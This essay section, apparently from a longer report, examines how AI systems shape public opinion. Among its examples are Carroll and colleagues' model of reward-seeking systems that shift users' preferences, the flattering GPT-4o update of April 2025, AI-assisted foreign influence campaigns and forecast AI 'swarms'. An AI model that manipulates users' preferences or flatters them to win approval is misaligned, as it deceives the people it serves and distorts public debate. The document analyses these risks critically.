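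### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

The baseline problem also arises in machine learning, where engineers train systems to satisfy people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods treat these preferences as fixed, although the system may change them.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to maximise a total score, or reward. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the user's state of mind, which they write as θ (the Greek letter theta):

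total score = Σ R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

At each step t, the system takes action a in situation s, which leads to the next situation. R is the score that a person in state θ would give that step. Since the system's actions can change θ, the designer has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, as roughly happens when a recommender system learns from clicks, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Converting him is therefore the best strategy over any period longer than two steps, and the system can learn this even if nobody wants Bob to believe in conspiracies.

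Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices of objective. Some closely resemble the baselines for public opinion.

| Preferences that do the scoring | Similar baseline | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | Opinion before the influence | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had if the system had done nothing | Opinion without the technology | Gives up on helping people improve on those views |
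| One set chosen as correct | Fully informed opinion | Somebody has to choose it |
| The user's at the end | None | Rewards any influence that the user ends up endorsing |

Making the system ignore the future doesn't reliably help either, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and damages the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious objective. It allows an influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could end up in, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The nuclear assistant would probably fail this test, since a user who opposes nuclear power would presumably object to being converted. In many cases, including Bob's, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

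The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe somebody who hates her first piano lessons and comes to love playing, and then the influence would look welcome. So the scores alone may not show whether a system corrupted someone or educated her. Carroll and colleagues deliberately keep their examples simple, and they assume we know how preferences change and what it would mean for the system to do nothing. They suggest that the model could extend to a group's combined preferences, but they don't work out how.

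Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis and looks for ways to tell good changes from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why someone's moral judgments changed, because a judgment that matured through reflection deserves more weight than random inconsistency. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with AI, so users' satisfaction does not prove that a system respected them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that a system tied to people's past preferences will become outdated as society changes.

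Even the preferences that developers collect for training depend on how developers ask for them. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed the question people answered when comparing two vehicle routes. The new wording significantly changed people's choices, though not in the direction the researchers intended.

Engineers continue to build systems of the kind that worries Carroll and colleagues. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from a simulated user, whose interests depend on what the user has seen and done before. Over ten rounds of recommendations, it produced more simulated engagement than the systems it was compared with. It may simply be better at finding what people already like, so this result doesn't show that it manipulates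 anyone. Its developers could help determine which is happening by holding the simulated user's interests fixed and measuring how much of the extra engagement remains.

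## Steering a population when nobody intends to

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though nobody wants him to become one. Something similar could happen to a whole population. A training method, a shared source of data or a widely copied design can push many people in the same direction even though nobody chose that direction, which makes it hard to say who has wronged them.

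### Where an unplanned push comes from

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 55% of answers that agree with them and 45% of answers that don't. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds that the model agrees with the user by 55/45. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree about 88% of the time after ten rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it also makes highly rated answers more likely. The people who collected the ratings may only have wanted to know which answers were helpful.

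Flattery moves each person further towards the view they already hold, so it mostly pushes people in different directions. If 60% of a population supports a policy, 40% opposes it, and everyone moves two points further towards their own side on a 100-point scale, average opinion rises by only 0.4 points. No votes change, although people may become harder to persuade.

A push in a single direction is more likely to come from the text models are trained on. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani point out that this text overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and that training then favours the most frequent patterns. Firms that use similar text will tend to produce models with similar slants. This may be why the nine models that edited social media posts mostly slanted them in similar directions.

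Firms also copy each other. Enríquez and colleagues describe a race to the bottom among platforms funded by advertising, in which competition for attention rewards divisive content. A copied design can spread a weakness even when it is better on average. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step in writing, became popular because it improves accuracy. But Sourati and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o had to learn the correct labels for vehicles, most of which fitted a simple rule and a few of which broke it. Chain-of-thought prompting made the model four times slower to learn them.

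### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The release finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

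The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that scored the model's answers during training, and it changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

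OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while before the update, and some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. But its launch process included no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't estimate how many people changed their minds. The account is good evidence that a company can unintentionally change how it influences hundreds of millions of people, but not that political opinions changed in those few days.

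### More uniform writing

In the slower case, language models make people's writing more alike. Sourati and colleagues review other people's experiments on this in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. When language models polish Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts become more similar in complexity, and it becomes harder to predict the writer's political affiliation, personality, gender or age.

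Models' opinions are uniform too. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions from the World Values Survey and a morality questionnaire a thousand times, using a setting meant to vary its answers. The answers still varied much less than people's do, and were closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

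People who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas produced more of them, in more detail, but their ideas were more like one another's. Each person therefore had a good reason to use it, even though the group lost some variety. Sourati and colleagues expect this loss to grow as people publish text that models helped them write and developers train the next models on it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked how long-term use changes people's thinking.

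People who write in similar ways may still hold different opinions. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers on both sides seem more extreme, so people could come to sound alike while appearing to disagree more. Some uniformity is also useful, since a standard language can make coordination easier and reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect, as Sourati and colleagues accept.

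### Young on injustice without culprits

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave her fullest account of injustices that many people produce without meaning to in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. In *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Barry and Ferracioli retell her story of Sandy, a low-skilled single mother in the United States who struggles to find a home she can afford. High house prices, low wages and the gendered division of labour put her at risk of homelessness, though nobody she deals with does anything notably wrong. For Young, the injustice is that anyone should be in such a vulnerable position.

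Structural injustice, as Young (2005) defines it in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, puts large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while it gives others the power to dominate or an abundance of resources. It arises when many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules.

We usually assign responsibility by looking for whoever voluntarily caused a harm and then blaming them, punishing them or making them pay. Young calls this the liability model and would keep it for a factory owner who breaks labour law. But it is a poor guide to the responsibilities of shoppers and retailers in the clothing trade, where the American chain J.C. Penney alone had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries.

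Young's alternative is the social connection model, on which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it. Finding one contributor guilty does not excuse the rest. The responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. To assign liability is to treat a wrong as a departure from a normal and acceptable state of affairs, whereas Young asks whether the normal state is acceptable. Her question is helpful when critics cannot agree on what undistorted opinion would look like.

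### Whether opinion steering fits

In his chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jonathan Wolff says that structural injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to think the harm is unjust.

The structure consists of accepted practices. A few firms supply assistants to much of the public. They train on ratings, reuse much of the same text, match their rivals' features and release updates that trial users like. Users prefer pleasant assistants and mostly leave the AI's wording as it is.

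Uniform writing is a clearer example of a structural problem than flattery, because no single firm can restore variety to the text that all of them learn from. Competition could sustain flattery, since a firm whose assistant flatters people less may lose them to one that flatters them more. But OpenAI reversed its April update on its own within a week, which suggests one company's mistake more than a structural problem.

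It is harder to say who suffers. If assistants moved everybody two points towards nuclear power, the only people disadvantaged, if any, might be those who oppose it. The slant in Sourati and colleagues' evidence has clearer victims, namely people whose views are scarce in the training text. Models often misrepresent such people even when told to speak for them. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer began with the caveat that the speaker might not be able to see the nuances of the US-Mexican border. If people increasingly learn what others think from such systems, these groups could find it harder to make themselves heard. That would be a reason to call the result unjust, because citizens are supposed to have an equal say, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

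Domination, in the republican sense of being exposed to someone else's power, is easier to establish. OpenAI changed how an assistant spoke to hundreds of millions of people and then changed it back, without needing permission from any of them. The reversal was a good decision, but users depended on the company to make it. Sourati and colleagues worry that a few dominant companies could also use this power deliberately. The charge of domination fits Young's definition well and doesn't depend on how far opinion has moved. But it is an objection to the firms' power, and it would apply even if their models had no slant.

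The comparison with clothing fails in one respect, because far fewer parties are involved here. Barry and Ferracioli think Young exaggerates how hard it is to trace responsibility even in Sandy's case, since politicians decided how much to spend on social housing. Tracing it should be easier still when one company can look up which training signal it changed and when.

### Manipulation, negligence or bad luck

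People who reject Young's description could say that the developers manipulated their users without intending to. They would need a definition of manipulation that doesn't require an aim to exploit anyone. Klenk's, which requires only disregard for reasons, comes closest. A training process that rewards whatever people like seems to qualify, but a process has no obvious attitude towards reasons, so the disregard would have to be the developers'. OpenAI also scored answers for correctness and for following its published rules. It apparently gave these criteria too little weight, which is not the same as disregarding them.

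Negligence requires that a developer owed its users some care, could have foreseen the danger, and harmed them by failing to take a reasonable precaution. The April episode meets most of these conditions. OpenAI knew about the risk, its testers had noticed something odd, and a test for flattery was practical enough that the company promised to add one afterwards. However, the harm has not been measured. A shared political slant is harder to call negligent, because there is no agreed neutral opinion to test a model against. But a developer could still check whether its model edits posts from both sides equally faithfully.

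The last possibility is that the outcome is bad but wrongs nobody. Estlund (2020) calls the question of how something can be wrong without culprits "the culprit problem." Wolff calls a merely unfortunate result of social processes structural harm, as opposed to structural injustice. This description is true only if nobody culpably failed to foresee or prevent the result and nobody was entitled to a different arrangement. It may well be true of the slant in the earliest chatbots, but it becomes less plausible as researchers publish measurements that developers can read.

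### When the firm knows

Maeve McKeown, in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, divides structural injustices into three kinds. An injustice is "pure" if nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it. It is "avoidable" if powerful parties could foresee and remedy it but fail to, and "deliberate" if they keep it going because they benefit from it.

Measuring a design's effects can move it from one category to another, even if the software stays the same, because measurement connects a result to a particular decision. Suppose a developer runs a large randomised trial and finds that a year with its assistant moves users two points towards one party. Until then, the shift might have been unforeseeable. If the developer finds a remedy and doesn't use it, the shift is avoidable. If it keeps the design because the slanted version holds people's attention longer, the shift is deliberate.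 Jude Browne similarly argues that structural injustices can turn into injustices for which someone is at fault.

Vittorio Bufacchi objects that McKeown's account leaves intention under-analysed. A firm could exploit this gap by saying that it knows about the shift but does not intend it, just as a dentist knows that an injection will hurt but does not aim to cause pain. One test is whether the firm's plan would fail if the effect disappeared. A company that keeps a flattering model because flattery keeps people subscribing intends the flattery, since its plan depends on it. But if a company keeps a model for its programming skill, knowing that it also shifts views on abortion, the company merely foresees the shift.

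Even so, the second company has chosen to let the shift continue, so it can no longer call the shift an accident. The dentist's defence is that the patient needs the treatment and has agreed to it. A firm that uses the same defence should be able to say what good its design does that a less slanted one would not, and should tell its users about the effect.

This reasoning applies once the finding is reliable, the firm can adopt a better design without giving up too much, and it has had time to switch. An estimate as uncertain as the one from Kalla's eight weeks of hidden persuasion would mostly justify running a larger trial. OpenAI had only its testers' impressions on 24 April. By Sunday it had clear evidence, and it acted that night. The update's effects were unintended at launch, but they would no longer have been if OpenAI had kept it for another month.

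A rule that held firms responsible only for effects they knew about would reward them for not testing. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford to test for such effects, so it should also be responsible for those a reasonable test would have found.

### Who should do what

Young doesn't think everyone who shares responsibility shares it equally. According to Barry and Ferracioli, her criteria are how much power people have over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how well they can work with others to do so. Developers have the most power and gain the most. They could test for flattery and one-sided shifts before each release and delay a launch when testers are uneasy, as OpenAI has promised to do even when the numbers look good. Enríquez and colleagues want developers of deliberation tools to judge the tools by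 how well they support informed and representative discussion instead of by engagement. Sourati and colleagues want developers to make preserving human diversity a central criterion, though they warn that some methods produce only superficial variety.

Regulators can ease the competitive pressure on careful developers. A common argument for labour standards, which Young mentions, is that a legal minimum protects decent employers from rivals who would undercut them. Likewise, if every large developer had to measure and publish its assistant's effects on opinion, a careful firm would be less likely to lose users to a rival that offered a flattering assistant and hid its effects. The regulator would not have to decide which opinions are correct. But it should probably not require every developer to pass the same test, because that could make the models even more alike.

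Young expects even the victims of an injustice to share responsibility for changing it, since they have the strongest interest in doing so and know things that others don't. In April, users noticed what OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company thanked those who spoke up. Users can also write a first draft before asking an assistant for help, which might preserve more of their own thinking, although one person doing this changes almost nothing for the public as a whole.

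One worry is that if everyone shares a responsibility, nobody will act on it. Developers can wait for regulators, regulators for better evidence, and users for developers. Barry and Ferracioli add that a model of responsibility that looks only to the future seems to excuse past inaction. A firm that did nothing for twenty years would owe no more than it did at the start, so it would have little incentive to act now.

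Young plays down blame because she thinks people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming companies such as Nike helped campaigners get ordinary shoppers to act against sweatshops. They also point out that several contributors can be liable at once, even if any one of them would have caused the harm alone.

Young never meant shared responsibility to abolish liability, so the two models can work together. Shared responsibility is a reason to assign specific tasks to specific parties, such as measuring an assistant's effect on opinion before each release. A developer given that task is at fault if it skips the measurement, regardless of what regulators and users have failed to do.

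## Foreign influence operations and collective self-determination

The fake accounts in the water company referendum belonged to domestic investors. Suppose a foreign government had run them instead and switched the same 100,000 votes. The deceived voters would have the same complaint, and the sale would still go through. Yet many people would be angrier, as if the foreign source made the wrong worse.

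One possible reason is that the investors took more than their equal share of influence, while the foreign government had no right to any share.

### Outsiders who pose as members

The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, in *Election Interference* (2020), argues that operations like Russia's in 2016 violate self-determination, the right of every people to choose its own political future. Democracies exercise this right through elections. In the Center on National Security's interview about the book, also titled *Election Interference* (2020), he points out that if people in Russia, Sweden and Senegal could all vote in an American election, Americans would no longer be choosing their own leader. Countries therefore have to limit who can vote, whether they draw the line at citizenship, permanent residency or somewhere else.

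Ohlin extends this boundary to the debate before the vote. Foreigners may take part if they make clear that they are outsiders, so Vladimir Putin could have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Donald Trump. Ohlin found it insidious that Russians took part in 2016 "while masquerading as Americans".

In an earlier paper, *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, Ohlin (2017) argued instead that Russia had replaced the will of the American people with its own. A critic could reply that the election result *was* the will of the American people. Ohlin answered that the election would have gone quite differently without the interference, but this makes the wrong depend on an effect that nobody had measured. The argument about boundaries doesn't depend on that effect, because an outsider who poses as a member breaks the rule whether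 or not the result changes.

### Nationality or disguise

On a rival view, the disguise wrongs voters, and the speaker's nationality hardly matters. Investors who pose as ordinary neighbours deceive people in much the same way as a foreign ministry that does so. In both cases, voters cannot allow for the speaker's interests, and they get a false impression of what their neighbours think.

This view does not easily account for money that crosses borders openly. Fabre (2018), in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, mentions the loans that Russian banks made to France's National Front before the 2017 presidential election. Many democracies ban or restrict such loans and donations. Ohlin's boundary explains why the bans make sense even if every voter knows where the money came from.

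Ohlin's argument fits some disguised speech less well. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its own current and former experts on the institute's list of affiliates, and none of them had heard of it. To American readers, the Russians behind the institute were posing as other foreigners, not as fellow Americans. Ohlin also objects to covert participation in general, which would cover this case, but that objection is mainly to the disguise.

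Nationality therefore seems to matter in its own right for votes and money. For speech, most of the wrong is in the disguise. Hiding a foreign government's role is especially serious, though, because that government won't have to live under the policy it recommends and may gain if the policy fails.

### Non-intervention and coercion

International law forbids states from intervening in each other's affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), after the United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and armed and trained the contras, a rebel force. Each state is free to decide certain matters for itself, including its political system and foreign policy. Intervention in these matters is wrongful when it uses coercion, which the court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

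Coercion usually takes the form "do this, or suffer that", but covert persuasion contains no such threat. Ohlin considers whether Russia made an implicit threat in 2016, either by warning voters that relations would get worse if they elected Hillary Clinton or by warning Clinton that it would release more of her party's emails unless she softened her policy. It is unclear whether Russia made either threat, and he concludes that the operation was certainly corrosive to democracy but may not have been coercive.

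One way to widen the rule is to accept that a threat can be coercive even if the threatened act is legal. Ohlin takes this idea from the US Supreme Court's decision in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, which held that Congress had coerced the states by threatening to withdraw health funding it had no duty to provide. This change would help address economic pressure, but the rule would still require a threat. Another proposal is to judge coercion by the scale and effect of the whole operation. That would cover a large covert campaign, but it might also cover Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, if it persuaded enough foreigners.

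Lawyers can also avoid the requirement of coercion by arguing that the foreign state usurped a function of government. Changing the vote count would clearly qualify. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Canada, Germany, Norway and Switzerland have named conducting elections as such a function, but only Switzerland explicitly mentioned disinformation. Parties and newspapers also persuade voters, so it is hard to describe persuasion as a government function that Russia took over.

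Ohlin prefers self-determination, which doesn't require coercion and treats the people, rather than the state, as the victim. However, international lawyers have used this right mainly for decolonisation and secession, and few states have invoked it against election interference. The law may still move in his direction, since coercion is an uncertain concept and, as the legal scholar Craig Forcese notes, may cover some covert efforts to manipulate elections.

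An article from Western University (2025) warns that the term "election interference" could become an empty accusation, like "fake news", if it covers every effort to influence opinion. A rule limited to states that conceal their role would avoid most of this danger, because it would not cover open argument.

### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

During the 2016 campaign, the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that impersonated Americans. Researchers and government investigators generally agree that the agency wanted to deepen the country's divisions and to help Trump, partly by encouraging disaffected liberals to abstain or vote for a third party.

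Russia also stole emails from Clinton's campaign and party. Ohlin recounts that the operatives first published them on a website supposedly run by a Washington insider, and hardly anyone noticed. The emails became a major story only after WikiLeaks published them and journalists wrote about them.

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen content from Russia's Internet Research Agency over two years. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen the agency's content over eight months. They then checked the feeds of 1,496 Americans who answered surveys in April 2016 and just before the election, and later reported how they had voted.

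Just 1% of these people accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

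Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's policy views, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate is that the posts lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

Even a gain of 0.78 points would probably not have decided the election. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the gain would be roughly 0.16 points across the electorate if Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. If all those votes came from Clinton, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.33 points, which is less than Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, one of the close states Clinton needed.

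The study has important limits. The researchers did not randomly assign who saw the posts, and they knew what was in people's feeds but not what people read. They also did not study Facebook or the stolen emails, so their results don't show that the Russian campaign as a whole had no effect.

They suggest that the posts may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that the posts had worked. Doubts about the 2016 result increased mistrust of elections more widely, which may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, critics who exaggerated the agency's power unintentionally helped it, much as repeating Alexander Nix's boasts may have damaged trust in Trinidad and Tobago.

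### Whether a failed operation wrongs its target

If the agency's posts changed no votes, they did not replace the will of the American people with Russia's, so Ohlin's 2017 argument would not apply to them. His argument about boundaries would still apply. A foreigner who votes illegally in a landslide does not change the result, but he has taken part in a decision that was not his to make. Fabre agrees that subverting an election violates democratic requirements "whether it is successful or not".

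If a foreign influence operation wrongs voters through its disguise, it may wrong them even when it fails, just as an intruder who naps in a stranger's bed wrongs the owner even if he does no damage.

The size of an influence operation's effect matters most in deciding how to respond. Exposing an operation or imposing sanctions requires only good evidence that it took place and of who was behind it. Annulling an election, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024, also discards the votes of people who were not deceived, so it should require evidence that the operation could have changed the result.

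### State campaigns with AI in 2026

Recent operations have used AI mostly to make familiar work easier. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October. In the first, Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America. They aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, though some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

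According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the people running the campaigns mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and only a small part of their AI use was for fake material. They sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. One report described impersonating an education authority in Peru to get schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

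The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. They also used it to write social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets.

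The Russian research centre is a hard case for Ohlin's argument about boundaries. Its local staff apparently did not know who employed them, and they did much of the research themselves in good faith. A Bolivian researcher who writes sincerely about her own country's politics is not an outsider posing as a member. But the people who chose her topics and hid their role are outsiders, so to cover this case Ohlin would have to apply his rule to whoever directs the speech as well as to the speaker.

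OpenAI said the two campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age. It is well placed to judge how people used its own models, but it can describe only the accounts it catches. Operatives who run freely downloadable models on their own computers would be much harder for it to detect.

### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of more automated influence operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act for themselves) that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms.

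Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are meant for the programs that collect training text for language models, which could then repeat the network's claims.

The remaining harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe are forecasts, which depend on how platforms and governments behave. One operator might run thousands of personas that test millions of variations on a message, infiltrate communities, harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, and make a fringe opinion look like common sense. Neither campaign in OpenAI's October report was a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues use the term, since people still did most of the planning and much of the writing.

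Swarms might overcome some of the Internet Research Agency's weaknesses. Its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, but software that maps social networks could place personas among undecided voters. Those personas could then hold persuasive conversations, but only with people willing to reply.

False consensus is probably the more serious danger, because people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think. They don't need to talk to anyone, only to notice that a view seems common. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. This would target the pretence that the accounts are independent, but a well-designed swarm of accounts could be hard to tell from a genuine burst of public anger.

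### Citizens' interest in hearing foreigners

American elections affect people all over the world, and voters may want to know what those people think. MacIntosh argues in *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities* that anyone with a stake in a decision should have a say in it. Many foreigners have a great deal at stake in American climate policy, though few care about road repairs in Cleveland. MacIntosh would require American media to carry some foreign journalism and would strengthen international bodies. He hopes that governments would have less reason to interfere covertly if they got a fair hearing. These proposals are compatible with banning foreigners from disguising their identity, and Ohlin already accepts that foreigners may speak openly.

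MacIntosh also defends hiding a speaker's identity in some cases. Suppose Putin has an excellent argument for cooperation that Americans would dismiss if they knew it was his. They might judge it more fairly if he published it anonymously. This is plausible for an argument that readers can check themselves, such as a calculation of what a trade deal would cost, but not for testimony. If a Russian operative claims to be a nurse in Ohio whose hospital has closed, readers have to take the operative's word for it, and the false identity prevents them from judging whether they should.

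A rule against falsely claiming to be a member would also allow anonymity, because a dissident could criticise American policy under a pseudonym without pretending to live in Ohio.

### Countries that have interfered themselves

The United States' own record of interference makes its position as a victim awkward. MacIntosh cites reports that it interfered in other countries more than 80 times in the last century, and at least three times as often as Russia. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that interventions by various states had not changed the law on intervention, because those states had not claimed a new legal right to intervene.

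Ohlin adds that past American interference doesn't prevent Americans from being victims. This argument is stronger if the right to self-determination belongs to the people and not to the government, because a voter who was 20 in 2016 bears no blame for what American officials did during the Cold War. MacIntosh suggests that interference in American elections might sometimes redress earlier wrongs. But redress is owed to the countries that suffered those wrongs, and it is hard to see how Russians would make amends to a Latin American country by deceiving American voters.

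The charge of hypocrisy is more damaging to governments. President Obama said that Russia had violated "established international norms of behavior" but did not say it had broken international law. Ohlin suggests that the Obama administration may have wanted to keep the option of running similar operations.

Some interference may also be justified. Fabre argues that voters have no right to authorise mass violations of human rights, so a foreign state may sometimes subvert an election to prevent them. Her example is the Yugoslav presidential election of 2000, which the Serbian strongman Slobodan Milošević lost to an American-backed opposition. She adds that the distrust such operations cause could still make them wrong overall.

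Her argument is plausible for someone like Milošević, whom an international tribunal had already indicted for crimes against humanity. But the intervening state usually judges its own case. Ohlin notes that Russia arguably saw a Clinton presidency as an existential threat, and a government that believes this about a foreign candidate will easily persuade itself that interfering is justified.

### Domestic manipulators

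Citizens can do as much damage to their own democracy as foreigners can. Schroeder and colleagues describe domestic political elites as major sources of disinformation, so a country that worries only about foreigners may overlook a larger problem at home. Politicians can also exploit the fear of foreign influence by dismissing genuine critics as foreign agents.

This is a good reason to take domestic manipulation more seriously, but it doesn't excuse foreign governments. Foreign manipulation is also harder to punish. Voters can remove a politician who deceives them and courts can punish a domestic company, but a foreign intelligence service is largely out of reach. Ohlin would therefore make it a crime for Americans to ask a foreign power to interfere. For disguised speech, a duty to disclose who pays for political accounts could apply to everyone. A platform could then act against hidden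 sponsors without first proving which country they came from.

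## Judging an AI assistant's default behaviour as a policy

Requiring sponsors of political accounts to identify themselves would do little about AI assistants, because people already know which company made the one they use. But they can't see how it answers everyone else. Suppose a voter asks whether a ballot measure on rent control is a good idea, and gets an accurate answer that spends slightly longer on the arguments in favour. Few people would object if a neighbour answered this way. But the assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so it makes more sense to judge it as a rule that a large organisation applies to the public.

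The companies that build assistants already think partly in these terms. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks it to picture the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and consider which way of responding would be best overall. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference.

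### Two million questions about one measure

Suppose 100 million people use the assistant and 2 million of them ask about rent control. If the slant changes the minds of one in 100 of those who ask, that is 20,000 people. If they all vote, and all switch from No to Yes, the gap between the two sides moves by 40,000 votes, or half a percentage point in a state where eight million people vote. An equally persuasive neighbour who talked to 50 people would probably change nobody's mind, and another neighbour might be arguing the other way. The assistant's answers all lean in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel out.

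Who is asking also matters. People with firm views on rent control have little reason to consult an assistant, so the askers probably include an unusual number of undecided voters. If 500,000 of the 2 million are undecided and nobody else is open to persuasion, an answer that persuades one in 100 askers overall persuades one in 25 of the undecided. The same answer reaches tenants, landlords, students who need both sides for an essay, and people who have already voted. The assistant often can't tell them apart, so it needs an answer that works reasonably well for all of them, even if it isn't ideal for any.

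The estimate of one in 100 may be too high. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* ("AI, tell me who to vote for"), notes that sociologists since the 1950s have found the media's influence on opinion to be limited and mostly indirect, because people follow their friends and social groups. He adds that in laboratory studies, chatbots' influence comes mainly from how they select and present information, and a developer's defaults affect both.

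An effect of this size is very hard to detect from outside. Suppose researchers randomly give some people the slanted answer and others a neutral one, then compare how many in each group favour the measure. If opinion is evenly split, they need roughly 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. (The number per group is about 3.92 divided by the square of the difference, here 0.01.) The total, about 78,000, is slightly more than took part in the whole British study of political issues. With 1,000 people per group, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about six points. If they also asked for opinions beforehand, and those answers explained three-quarters of the variation in the later ones, they would need about 10,000 people per group to detect a one-point difference.

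The company could run this experiment much more easily, since it would need only 4% of the people who ask about the measure. But it would have to survey them and, if it did so before the vote, knowingly give half of them a worse answer. Testing the answers instead of the people is cheaper and less objectionable, and is how OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias.

### What the companies ask of their models

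Anthropic's constitution says that because all copies of a Claude model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It also warns that if Claude nudged people towards its own views, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same. On politics, it compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state plainly what it shows and avoid false balance.

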